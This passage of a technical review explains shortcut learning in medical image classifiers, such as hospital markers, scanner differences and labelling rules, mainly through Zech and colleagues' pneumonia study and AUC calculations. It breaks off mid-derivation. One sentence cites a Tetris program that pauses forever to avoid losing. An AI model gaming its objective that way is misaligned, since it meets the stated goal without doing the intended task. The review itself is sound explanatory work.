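# Hospital, scanner and acquisition shortcuts in medical imaging models

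## What a shortcut is and how it gets into a medical image

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals. They found that a network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, partly from the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Pneumonia was far more common in images from one system than in those from the others, so a pneumonia model could score well by identifying the hospital system, without finding anything in the lungs.

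A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not evidence of the disease the model should detect. The models are image classifiers, now mostly neural networks, that take a medical image and output a probability of disease. Their developers want that probability to depend on the patient's body. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cues diagnostic models have exploited instead include scanner type, text markers, chest drains and surgical ink. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) notes that other names for the problem include spurious correlation, confounding and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's posture.

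In 2020, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the general account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions, and argued that failures in image recognition, language processing and game playing were one problem. Their examples included a classifier that fails to recognise cows on a beach because the cows in its training images stood on grass, a Tetris program that pauses the game forever to avoid losing, and Zech's pneumonia model.

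### From the order to the label

Doctors fit care to the likelihood of disease. An old man who has fallen and cannot stand gets an urgent order for a hip X-ray, while a younger woman with a long-standing ache gets a routine one. The paperwork alone therefore carries a good deal of diagnostic information before anyone takes an image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined 23,602 hip radiographs and 19 facts about the patient and the care, including the priority of the order, the department, the scanner, the technician and the radiologist. Fifteen of the 19 had a statistically significant association with fracture, and the other four had one on at least one scanner.

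The order also determines where the image is taken. Patients who can walk go to the radiology department, while a technician brings a portable machine to the ward for those too ill to leave their beds. Zech and colleagues knew the type of 39,574 radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, of which 31,838 were portable. Among the portable images, 41.1% of those from the inpatient wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive lettering for the side of the body and the portable scanner. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

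A bedside film also differs in geometry. A standing patient faces the detector, and the beam passes from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA). A patient in bed has the detector behind the back, and the beam passes from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP). The heart is then further from the detector, so its shadow is larger. Radiologists allow for this. In *Mask of Truth*, a study of how models respond when researchers hide parts of an image, one radiologist remarked that the diagnosis in one case was "heavily dependent on whether it is AP or PA".

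Another possible shortcut is the laterality marker, the metal token or printed letter that shows left or right. Its design and position vary between hospitals and machines, so it can come to predict disease, as it does in PadChest, a public collection of some 160,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in Alicante. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) divided PadChest's images by manufacturer and noted an "R" in the corner of those from Imaging Dynamics machines. In the paper's training data, 29 of the 34,683 images from these machines showed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), or roughly 0.08%, against 219 of the 34,439 images from Philips machines, or 0.64%. A network that recognised the "R" could therefore use it as evidence against a collapsed lung. The letter is almost useless for predicting an enlarged heart,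 which appears in 8.7% of the Imaging Dynamics images and 9.3% of the Philips images. An object in an image becomes a shortcut only when a particular dataset pairs it with a particular label.

Before a doctor sees the image, software converts the detector's raw readings into shades of grey using a look-up table, and many vendors also smooth away noise to make the image easier to read. Using X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* that applying the look-up tables narrowed the differences in pixel statistics between manufacturers. In a dataset where only some images have had the tables applied, contrast therefore contains a manufacturer's signature, and compression for storage can add another.

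Each stored image has a header in DICOM, the common standard for medical image files, with fields such as the machine and the view. A researcher could use the header to check whether the view predicts the disease, but that information can be missing or wrong. In the data of Selby and colleagues, the series description field named a projection in only 56.5% of files, and relying on it would have meant mistaking a side view for a frontal one in 2.9% of those. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post about the Zech study, points out that the large public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has no field for whether a film was portable. The pixels can therefore contain information about the care that is missing from the accompanying records.

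The last step is labelling what the image shows. A radiologist writes a report, and radiologists differ in how readily they mention a possible pneumonia. Software then converts the report into a yes or no, because labelling a hundred thousand images by hand is impractical. The NIH used a program with handwritten grammatical rules. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports themselves, fitted a statistical model to the words and short phrases in them, and used it to label the rest. This model counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist raised the disease as a possibility. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. The researchers attributed the gap to sicker patients and a looser labelling rule at Mount Sinai, and they thought either could produce large differences between datasets. So the look of a hospital's images can predict the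 label even where it does not predict the disease. Labelling also introduces mistakes. In PadChest, Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray annotated with lung diseases.

### How illness leaves traces outside the diseased organ

Disease affects where and how a patient is imaged, and the place and method leave marks in the pixels. This usual causal explanation fits bedside X-rays well. A patient with failing lungs has to stay in bed, so staff use a portable machine. The resulting image is taken from front to back, contains that machine's noise and may have the word PORTABLE in a corner.

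Sometimes, though, a third factor explains both the illness and the difference in appearance. For example, a hospital that admits severe cases may also happen to own certain scanners. Its patients are sicker and its images look different, but neither caused the other. Statisticians call this third factor a confounder, and *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference* (2019) uses the word in that strict sense for brain scans, where field strength, manufacturer and head position all alter the image. Writers on shortcuts tend to use the word more loosely, calling the scanner a confounder whenever it is linked to both the image's appearance and the likelihood of disease, regardless of what causes what.

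The direction of the causes matters for testing. A link that depends on one hospital's patients and equipment will usually break when the model moves to another hospital. The link between portable films and serious illness will hold, because doctors everywhere order portable films for patients who cannot get up. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* points out that a model could rely on this cue at different hospitals and still score reasonably well. Such a cue would barely count as a shortcut under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, which requires failure in new conditions. It is still useless to the doctor, who ordered the X-ray to learn about the lungs and already knew that the patient was in bed.

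Using a single machine does not remove the problem either. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a paper on an imaging technique that combines laser light with ultrasound, warns that sensors age and that engineers update software and replace parts. If a team images patients in spring and healthy volunteers in autumn, the state of the machine correlates with the diagnosis.

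### Four kinds of cue

The easiest cues to spot are objects and text that staff add to the scene, such as laterality markers, the word PORTABLE, or a ruler or surgical ink beside a mole. In *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024), researchers labelled 22,012 breast X-rays by hand and found circular skin markers on 22 to 23% of them and triangular ones on 5%. They had chosen some of the images because a model predicted markers there, so the markers may well be less common in ordinary practice.

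Signs of treatment are also objects in the image, but they are there because someone has already made a diagnosis. A chest drain, for example, is used to treat a collapsed lung that has already been found. A model that relies on the drain will do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Patient position changes how large the heart appears, the angle of the ribs and the way fluid settles, so there is no single mark to paint over. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the supine view, with the patient lying on their back, as an example of a feature that signals sicker patients and that networks may find easier to encode than the disease.

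The remaining signals are spread over the whole image, such as detector noise, smoothing, compression and overall contrast, and people often cannot see them. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) simulated both image-wide and localized signals. They added faint noise across the image to represent scanners and scanning protocols, and small squares to represent hospital tags and treatment devices. Real scanners may leave both kinds of signal at once. Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether the pattern they saw for one manufacturer came from its noise or from the "R" in the corner.

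*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Medical Imaging Contextualized Confounder Taxonomy, the closest thing to a standard scheme. It divides confounders into those that come from the patient and those that come from the environment. Patient confounders are demographic (sex, age, race) or anatomical. Environmental confounders are either "external", meaning physical or virtual things in the image such as tags and hospital devices, or "imaging", such as noise, motion blur and differences in intensity. Markers and drains both count as external, but it seems worth separating them because a marker shows where the patient was, while a drain shows what a doctor had already concluded. Position doesn't fit neatly into the scheme, because staff choose it but it changes how the anatomy looks.

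### How a classifier learns, and how its makers score it

Training starts with a network that has millions of adjustable numbers (almost seven million in the one Zech and colleagues used). The network receives an image and produces a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This process repeats many times over the whole collection of images. The loss does not refer to lungs or bones, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that brings the score closer to the label.

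Developers split their data into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers use the tuning set, which many papers call the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They don't use the test set until the end. Zech and colleagues put 70% of patients in the training set, 10% in the tuning set and 20% in the test set, and kept all of a patient's images in the same set. A test is internal if its images come from the same hospitals as the training images, and external if they come from hospitals that supplied no training data. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting guideline for studies that extract measurements from medical images, uses these terms in the same way.

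Ten invented patients are enough to show the usual measures.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Bedside X-ray | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.90 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.80 |
| C | no | yes | 0.70 |
| D | yes | yes | 0.60 |
| E | no | no | 0.40 |
| F | yes | no | 0.35 |
| G | no | no | 0.30 |
| H | no | no | 0.20 |
| I | no | no | 0.15 |
| J | no | no | 0.10 |

Four of the ten patients have pneumonia, so the prevalence is 40%. Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as positive. Three of the four patients with pneumonia are then positive, a sensitivity of 75%, and five of the six healthy ones are negative, a specificity of 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would catch patient F and raise the sensitivity to 100%, but it would also cause a false alarm for E and lower the specificity to 67%.

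The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased patient scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Four diseased and six healthy patients make 24 pairs, and the diseased patient scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Only the order of the scores matters. In the NIH data, where pneumonia is rare, one film with a predicted probability of only 5% ranked above 97.5% of the rest. Prevalence matters again once doctors act on the result. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a prevalence of 1%, a thousand patients would produce seven or eight correct alarms and 165 false ones.

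A rule that ignores the lungs and calls every bedside X-ray pneumonia would flag A, B, C and D, the same patients the model flags at a threshold of 0.5. The rule and the model therefore have the same sensitivity and specificity, so a developer couldn't tell from those two measures whether the model had learned to detect pneumonia or bedside X-rays. The rule's AUC, with ties counted as half, is 0.79.

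Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of this ambiguity. They trained a small network to separate stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of its picture and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, position or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. No one could have told from the training pictures alone which of these rules the researchers intended. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes around, which means that it had learned position. The researchers attribute networks' preference for easy rules to the training procedure, which favours simple functions, and to the standard loss, which tends to stop a network from learning more once it has a simple predictor that works. Collecting more data of the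 same kind rarely helps, because the new data contain the same easy cue.

A model can learn a cue that people cannot see. Juodelyte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to detect lung masses on CT scans, after smoothing some of the diseased training images too slightly for the eye to notice. In the test set, they smoothed only the healthy images. As the share of smoothed images among the diseased training cases rose, the test AUC of networks pretrained on everyday photographs fell from 0.70 to 0.01, meaning that they rated almost every healthy scan as more likely to show a mass than almost every diseased one. The AUC of networks pretrained on medical scans fell only from 0.83 to 0.60. A planted cue that tracks the disease perfectly is a harder test than most hospital data, and the researchers acknowledge that their artefacts are less varied than real ones.

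## A pneumonia model tested at other hospitals

Before their pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues knew of no one who had tested whether an X-ray-reading network stayed accurate at hospitals that had supplied none of its training images. They rebuilt CheXNet, a published pneumonia detector whose developers had trained and tested it on the NIH collection, and ran versions of it on 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

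| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Labelled pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Source of labels | handwritten rules | statistical model | human coders |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were bedside films of inpatients, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The NIH did not publish its mix of inpatients and outpatients, but the researchers guessed that it included many outpatients because pneumonia was about as rare there as in Indiana.

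Zech and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels to fit the network. They suspected that this loses fine detail in the lungs and so makes a network more likely to rely on coarse cues. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. Each model predicted nine findings at once, which the researchers expected to help training, but they analysed only pneumonia.

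### Internal and external scores

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and each P value compares an external score with the same model's internal score.

| Training images | Test images | Type of test | AUC | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | internal | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | external | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | <0.001 |
| NIH | Indiana | external | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | 0.580 |
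| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | internal | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | external | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | <0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | external | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | 0.273 |
| Both | Both | internal | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | |
| Both | Indiana | external | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) | 0.001 |

Three of the five external scores were significantly lower: the NIH model's at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model's at the NIH, and the joint model's at Indiana. The two single-hospital models also scored a little lower at Indiana than on their own hospital's images, but chance could explain differences of that size.

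The joint model had the largest drop, but its 0.815 was the best score any of the three models achieved at Indiana, so there is no sign that pooling the training data made the model worse there. The drop was large because the internal score was so high, and much of that score came from mixing two hospitals in one test set. The joint model scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, while ranking images by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the mixture. The joint model did no worse at Indiana than within either hospital, but the internal test on the mixture was a poor predictor of its score there.

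Zech and colleagues imagined the model as a screening tool and set a separate threshold for each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. The joint model then correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test set, but only 23% at Indiana. A hospital there that relied on the pooled result would have been badly surprised, because more than three quarters of its patients without pneumonia would have had a false alarm. Even the Indiana result is generous, since a hospital could set its own threshold this way only if it had labelled images of its own.

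### Identifying the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from instead of a disease, this time including some Indiana images in the training data. On new images, it correctly identified the hospital system for 22,050 of 22,062 from the NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

The researchers then looked for the parts of the image that identified the hospital. The last stage of a DenseNet's region-by-region analysis produces a seven-by-seven grid, with a set of numbers for each square. The network normally averages the squares before making a prediction. The researchers instead applied the final calculation to each square separately, which gave 49 hospital predictions per image. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 squares per image each identified the NIH with at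 least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such squares. The corners contributed most. When the researchers adjusted their maps of these contributions to show only the most influential places, the metal laterality marker stood out.

They concluded that the marker made identification trivial but that the network did not need it, because most of the image contained traces of its origin. They suggested differences in acquisition, processing or compression as possible sources. The conclusion is probably right, but the maps support it less strongly than they appear to. Each square in the final grid draws on a much wider area of the original image, as *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* acknowledges, so a square over the lungs may still respond to a marker some way off. Cutting out the marker before the network receives the image avoids this problem. Compton,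 Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *When More is Less*, keeping only an eight-by-eight-pixel patch from the centre of each X-ray in four public collections. A network trained on these patches could still tell which pair of collections an image came from with 99.6% accuracy.

Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, across 5,805 ward images and 449 emergency images. It could have used differences in machine, greyscale and lettering that the researchers had at first overlooked. They warned that training and using a model at a single hospital may not avoid the problem.

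The warning is fair, although this particular cue was of very little use for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia was only somewhat more common on the wards, which supplied more than nine tenths of the portable images. Based on the published counts, a model that ranked these patients by department alone would have an AUC of about 0.51, so a network could detect the department perfectly and gain almost nothing from using it.

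The main limit of the hospital experiment is that the network that identified hospitals was not the one that predicted pneumonia. Its success shows that the pixels contained information about the hospital, not that the pneumonia model relied on it. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* presents heat maps for the pneumonia model. In one NIH film with signs of infection in the lower right lung, the map has negative values over two of the most suspicious areas and its highest values along the bottom edge of the frame. In another, the word PORTABLE and the laterality marker count towards pneumonia. These examples are suggestive, but a few chosen images cannot show how often a model behaves this way. Heat maps are also doubtful evidence. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that a DenseNet's maps concentrated on the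 chest whether its findings were correct or wrong.

### Changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients, or about 1,000, had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. In the balanced cohort, 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia. At one extreme, the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, and at the other the figures were reversed. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana images.

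| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

In the balanced cohort, where the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the internal and external scores were nearly the same (P = 0.88). As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal score rose and the external score, measured at Indiana, fell.

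The rise in internal performance is hard to explain unless the networks learned to favour whichever hospital had more pneumonia in their training data. The test sets changed along with the training sets, but that alone can't account for the results. A network that happened to give all Mount Sinai images slightly higher scores, for reasons unrelated to prevalence, would do better on a test set in which most of the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but worse on one in which most of it came from the NIH. Internal performance rose in both cases. This is much stronger evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue than the hospital-identification test provides, because the researchers changed how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia and the models' behaviour changed with it.

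The fall at Indiana is less certain. The AUC fell from 0.732 with the balanced cohort to 0.641 with the most lopsided Mount Sinai cohort, but the confidence intervals overlap for much of their length. The difference could still be real, particularly as both networks scored the same patients, and a paired test could show whether it is. Zech and colleagues tested each cohort's internal score against its own external score, but they report no tests comparing the external scores with each other. A low P value in the tests they report can come entirely from the inflated internal score.

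All of the Indiana results rest on only 39 patients with pneumonia. The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), gives the specificity at Indiana for each cohort. With the threshold set to catch 38 of the 39, the network from the balanced cohort correctly cleared 4.8% of healthy patients, while the one from the most lopsided Mount Sinai cohort cleared 10.2%. The second network did better even though the hospital was a stronger clue to pneumonia in its training data. The difference is most likely noise, because with so few cases the threshold depends on one or two low-scoring pneumonia patients. The AUC is steadier because it uses all 39, and it fell with each step away from the balanced cohort in either direction, so a real effect is plausible.

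In the most lopsided cohorts, all but about ten of the 1,000 pneumonia cases came from a single hospital. The network learned pneumonia almost entirely from that hospital's patients, under that hospital's labelling rule. Either might also make it less accurate in Indiana, even if it did not use an image's source to predict pneumonia. The model trained only on Mount Sinai's images scored 0.756 at Indiana, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but that model had many more pneumonia cases to learn from.

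### What else can lower an external score

A model may score lower at a new hospital because a shortcut no longer works, but other differences between the two tests could also explain the drop. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, list five things that can differ between development and use: the patients, how common the disease is, how it appears, how staff acquire the images and how people annotate them. Only a change in acquisition, or in its link with disease, fits the usual explanation that the model relied on markers or scanner differences. All five probably differed between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

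*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* shows with simulated data and a case study that the AUC depends on the mix of cases as well as on whether the model's predictions are valid. Patients are easier to rank when some are very ill and the rest are healthy than when all are moderately ill. A sound model can therefore score lower at a second hospital because the cases there are harder, and easier cases can keep a faulty model's score from falling.

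Differences in labelling are the most serious alternative explanation for the pneumonia results. Mount Sinai's labelling rule was looser, so the NIH model was scored there by a different criterion from the one it had learned. Mount Sinai's labelling software also made mistakes. When Zech and colleagues checked it on 122 held-out reports, it identified 34 of 41 pneumonia cases and correctly labelled 74 of the 81 others as negative. Two trained coders produced Indiana's labels, according to *RTEX*, a paper on automatic captions for X-rays.

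Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argued that the main obstacle to generalization is the labels rather than the images. They trained models on several large public collections and tested each model on the others. The models detected enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs well across collections. For pneumonia, the model trained on the NIH collection did poorly on the others, and models trained on the others did poorly on the NIH images but well elsewhere. The researchers reasoned that if differences in the images were to blame, one would not expect more than half of the findings to transfer. They also compared the NIH's labels with labels that other groups had since given the same images. For pneumonia, the F1 score for agreement on positive cases was as low as 10%, where 100% means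 that both sets of labels mark the same images as positive.

That last figure weakens any conclusion drawn from a pneumonia score on NIH images, including two of the three significant drops in the 2018 study. The argument from uneven transfer is weaker, because shortcuts would produce the same pattern. An enlarged heart is easy to see even in a small image, so a network has little need for other cues, while pneumonia is often faint. Compton and colleagues suggest this may be why adding a second hospital's data almost always helped their models with enlarged hearts but often hurt them with pneumonia. Both explanations can also be true, because if one hospital applies the label more freely, recognising that hospital becomes a good way to predict the label.

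This problem affects the engineered cohorts less, because all five used the same two labelling systems, and differences between those systems cannot by themselves explain why the internal score rose in both directions. In the plain comparisons between hospitals, labelling differences cannot be ruled out in this way.

### Evidence from more hospitals

Compton and colleagues tested whether pooling images from two hospitals improves a model, using the NIH collection, PadChest, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, they trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on both hospitals' images, then tested both models on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, diseased and healthy at each hospital, and recorded accuracy in the worst group instead of the AUC. In 47 of 108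 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

They also checked whether the hospital was responsible. A model that treats the high-prevalence hospital as a sign of disease should become more accurate on that hospital's diseased patients and the other hospital's healthy ones, and less accurate on everyone else. Better recognition of disease should not reduce accuracy for any group. In 37 of the 47 cases, the accuracies changed as a hospital shortcut would predict. This test doesn't require a third hospital, and it is stricter than looking for a simple drop in performance because the errors have to fall on particular patients. It is still indirect. The researchers note that they did not determine why diseases differed so much, and that inconsistent labels could contribute.

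In a larger comparison, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of the same four collections and tested them on all four. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, to remove one known source of trouble, but external scores still fell sharply in many cases. A DenseNet trained on PadChest had an average AUC across six categories of 0.944 on new PadChest images, 0.814 on the NIH images and 0.578 on the Boston images.

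Lost shortcuts alone do not explain other results. Of the networks trained on CheXpert, ResNet101 did better on PadChest (0.880) than on CheXpert itself (0.816), while ResNeXt101, a similar network, scored 0.831 on CheXpert but only 0.543 on PadChest. Both networks had the same training images, test images and labels. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, so it is unclear how much of this gap is due to design and how much to chance. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also disagreed with many of them.

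In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to divide a drop in performance into its causes. They studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from four centres and seven annotators, and measured how well a model's outline overlapped with the annotator's. Annotation was the largest cause of loss when the annotator changed, averaging 7.4%, and acquisition was the largest when the imaging centre changed, averaging 6.5%. The spread around each average was larger than the average itself, so neither figure would serve as a correction for a new hospital.

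For pneumonia, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) isolates the scanner's effect by editing PadChest X-rays to look as though a different machine had taken them, then running the classifier again. The patient and the label stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit. The estimated changes had the same direction as the real ones in every combination of model and shift. For Philips machines, they were also close in size to the real drop, which simpler image alterations underestimated. The estimates are less reliable if the editing software changes more than the scanner would. For example, if the software learned from data in which one machine's patients were sicker, it may add slight signs of illness along with the scanner's noise.

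## Why a test set from the same hospitals hides the shortcut

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random share of their patients. Apart from chance differences, the training and test sets then have the same mix of hospitals, the same rate of disease at each one, and the same scanners and markers. If Mount Sinai supplies most of the pneumonia cases in the training images, it does so in the test images too, and a rule that gives every Mount Sinai film a higher score works equally well on both.

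When a test set mixes hospitals with different pneumonia rates, a network predicts the labels better if it takes the hospital into account. Suppose a film shows signs that are three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia are then three times what they were before anyone saw the film. In the joint test set of Zech and colleagues, about 35.8% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images had a pneumonia label. (These two figures are not in the paper, but they follow from its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.) If the signs mean the same at both hospitals, the film has a 63% chance of a pneumonia label at Mount Sinai and a 3.5% chance at the NIH. A network that gave both films the same score would be further from the labels on average. Training therefore moves the network towards using the hospital, and this improves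 its results on a test set with the same mixture.

### How this differs from overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training images. Its accuracy falls on new images, even those from the same hospital, so an ordinary test set exposes the problem. Zech and colleagues checked their networks on the tuning set throughout training and stopped when the results there no longer improved. This guards well against overfitting, but the tuning images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so any use of the hospital as a cue would have made the results look better. Cross-validation, in which developers repeat the training and hold out a different part of the data each time, has the same weakness. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* that biases in how hospitals acquire their data are spread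 equally over all the parts.

Keeping all of a patient's films on one side of the split doesn't remove the shortcut either. It prevents a network from recognising the anatomy of a patient it saw in training and repeating the label. This was a real danger at Mount Sinai, which had more than three images per patient on average, and the researchers' split removed it. But a hospital's marker or greyscale appears on the films of thousands of patients, so it remains on both sides. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) describes a public collection in which almost all the images without a tumour come from one source. Even with the patients carefully separated, a model could still pick out the tumour-free scans by their source.

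Ong Ly and colleagues tried to measure how much of an internal score could come from cues of this kind. They used 13 datasets, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and discharge notes, and split the training data by patient. They randomly shuffled the contents of every sample. A shuffled X-ray keeps the same pixel values but no longer shows the heart, lungs or ribs. Models trained on shuffled data still had an average AUC of 0.73 on internal tests, but only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere. Models trained on unshuffled data averaged 0.87 internally and 0.68 externally.

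The shuffled models show what information was available, but an ordinary model may not use all of it. Overall brightness can also reflect the patient's body. The researchers mention obesity, which raises the risk of an enlarged heart. They still proposed predicting the external score by subtracting the shuffled model's advantage over chance from the internal score. For a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, this predicted an AUC of 0.73, which matched its score on CheXpert. For a model trained on CheXpert, it predicted 0.72, but the external scores were 0.76 and 0.77, closer to the uncorrected internal score of 0.79.

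### The AUC from the hospital alone

To see how high a model can score without finding any disease, suppose it gives every image from the high-prevalence hospital the same score and every image from the other hospital a lower one. Let *a* be the share of diseased cases that come from the high-prevalence hospital, and *b* the share of healthy cases that come from it. Diseased-healthy pairs then fall into four types, and ties again count as half. The percentages below are for the joint test set of Mount Sinai (high prevalence) and NIH (low prevalence) images.

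| Diseased image | Healthy image | Share of pairs | Joint test set | Credit for ranking by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | *a*(1 − *b*) | 73.7% | 1 |
| High | High | *ab* | 18.2% | ½ |
| Low | Low | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 6.5% | ½ |
| Low | High | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1.6% | 0 |

Multiplying each share by its credit and adding up gives

AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½*ab* + ½(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = ½(1 + *a* − *b*).

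The inferred prevalences imply about 3,003 pneumonia cases among the 8,388 Mount Sinai test images and 265 among the 22,062 NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 3,003 of the 3,268 images with pneumonia (*a* = 0.919) and 5,385 of the 27,182 without it (*b* = 0.198). The formula gives an AUC of 0.860. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this ranking, which they ran only after an external review of their analysis.

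The same formula works for any cue that is either present or absent. Among the ten invented patients in the first section, three of the four with pneumonia and one of the six without had a bedside film. The formula gives ½(1 + 0.75 − 0.167), or 0.79, which matches the result from counting pairs. It also gives a baseline for the engineered cohorts, assuming the test patients had the planned proportions. Ranking by hospital would score 0.50 in the balanced cohort, 0.71 where the prevalences were 9% and 1%, and 0.76 where they were 9.9% and 0.1%. The networks' internal scores rose in the same order.

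### Which pairs the joint model ordered correctly

A real model also extracts something from the lungs, so its AUC within each hospital is above 0.5. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, showed that the AUC of a mixed population is always an average of the AUCs for each type of pair, weighted by that type's share of all pairs. In their study of whether risk scores treat social groups alike, one score for violent reoffending had an AUC of 0.737 among black defendants and 0.701 among white ones. Across the groups, it correctly ordered 81.3% of pairs in which the white defendant had not reoffended and the black one had, but only 60.4% of pairs the other way round. The AUCs within groups can therefore be a poor guide to how well a score ranks people across groups. The overall AUC can also be high even when the model performs poorly within a group. Sudjianto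 and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give a six-case example with an overall AUC of 0.889 in which the model does no better than chance within one of the two groups.

For the joint pneumonia model, three of the numbers are known: 0.931 overall, 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Let *x* be the share of pairs ordered correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and *y* the share when it is the other way round. Then

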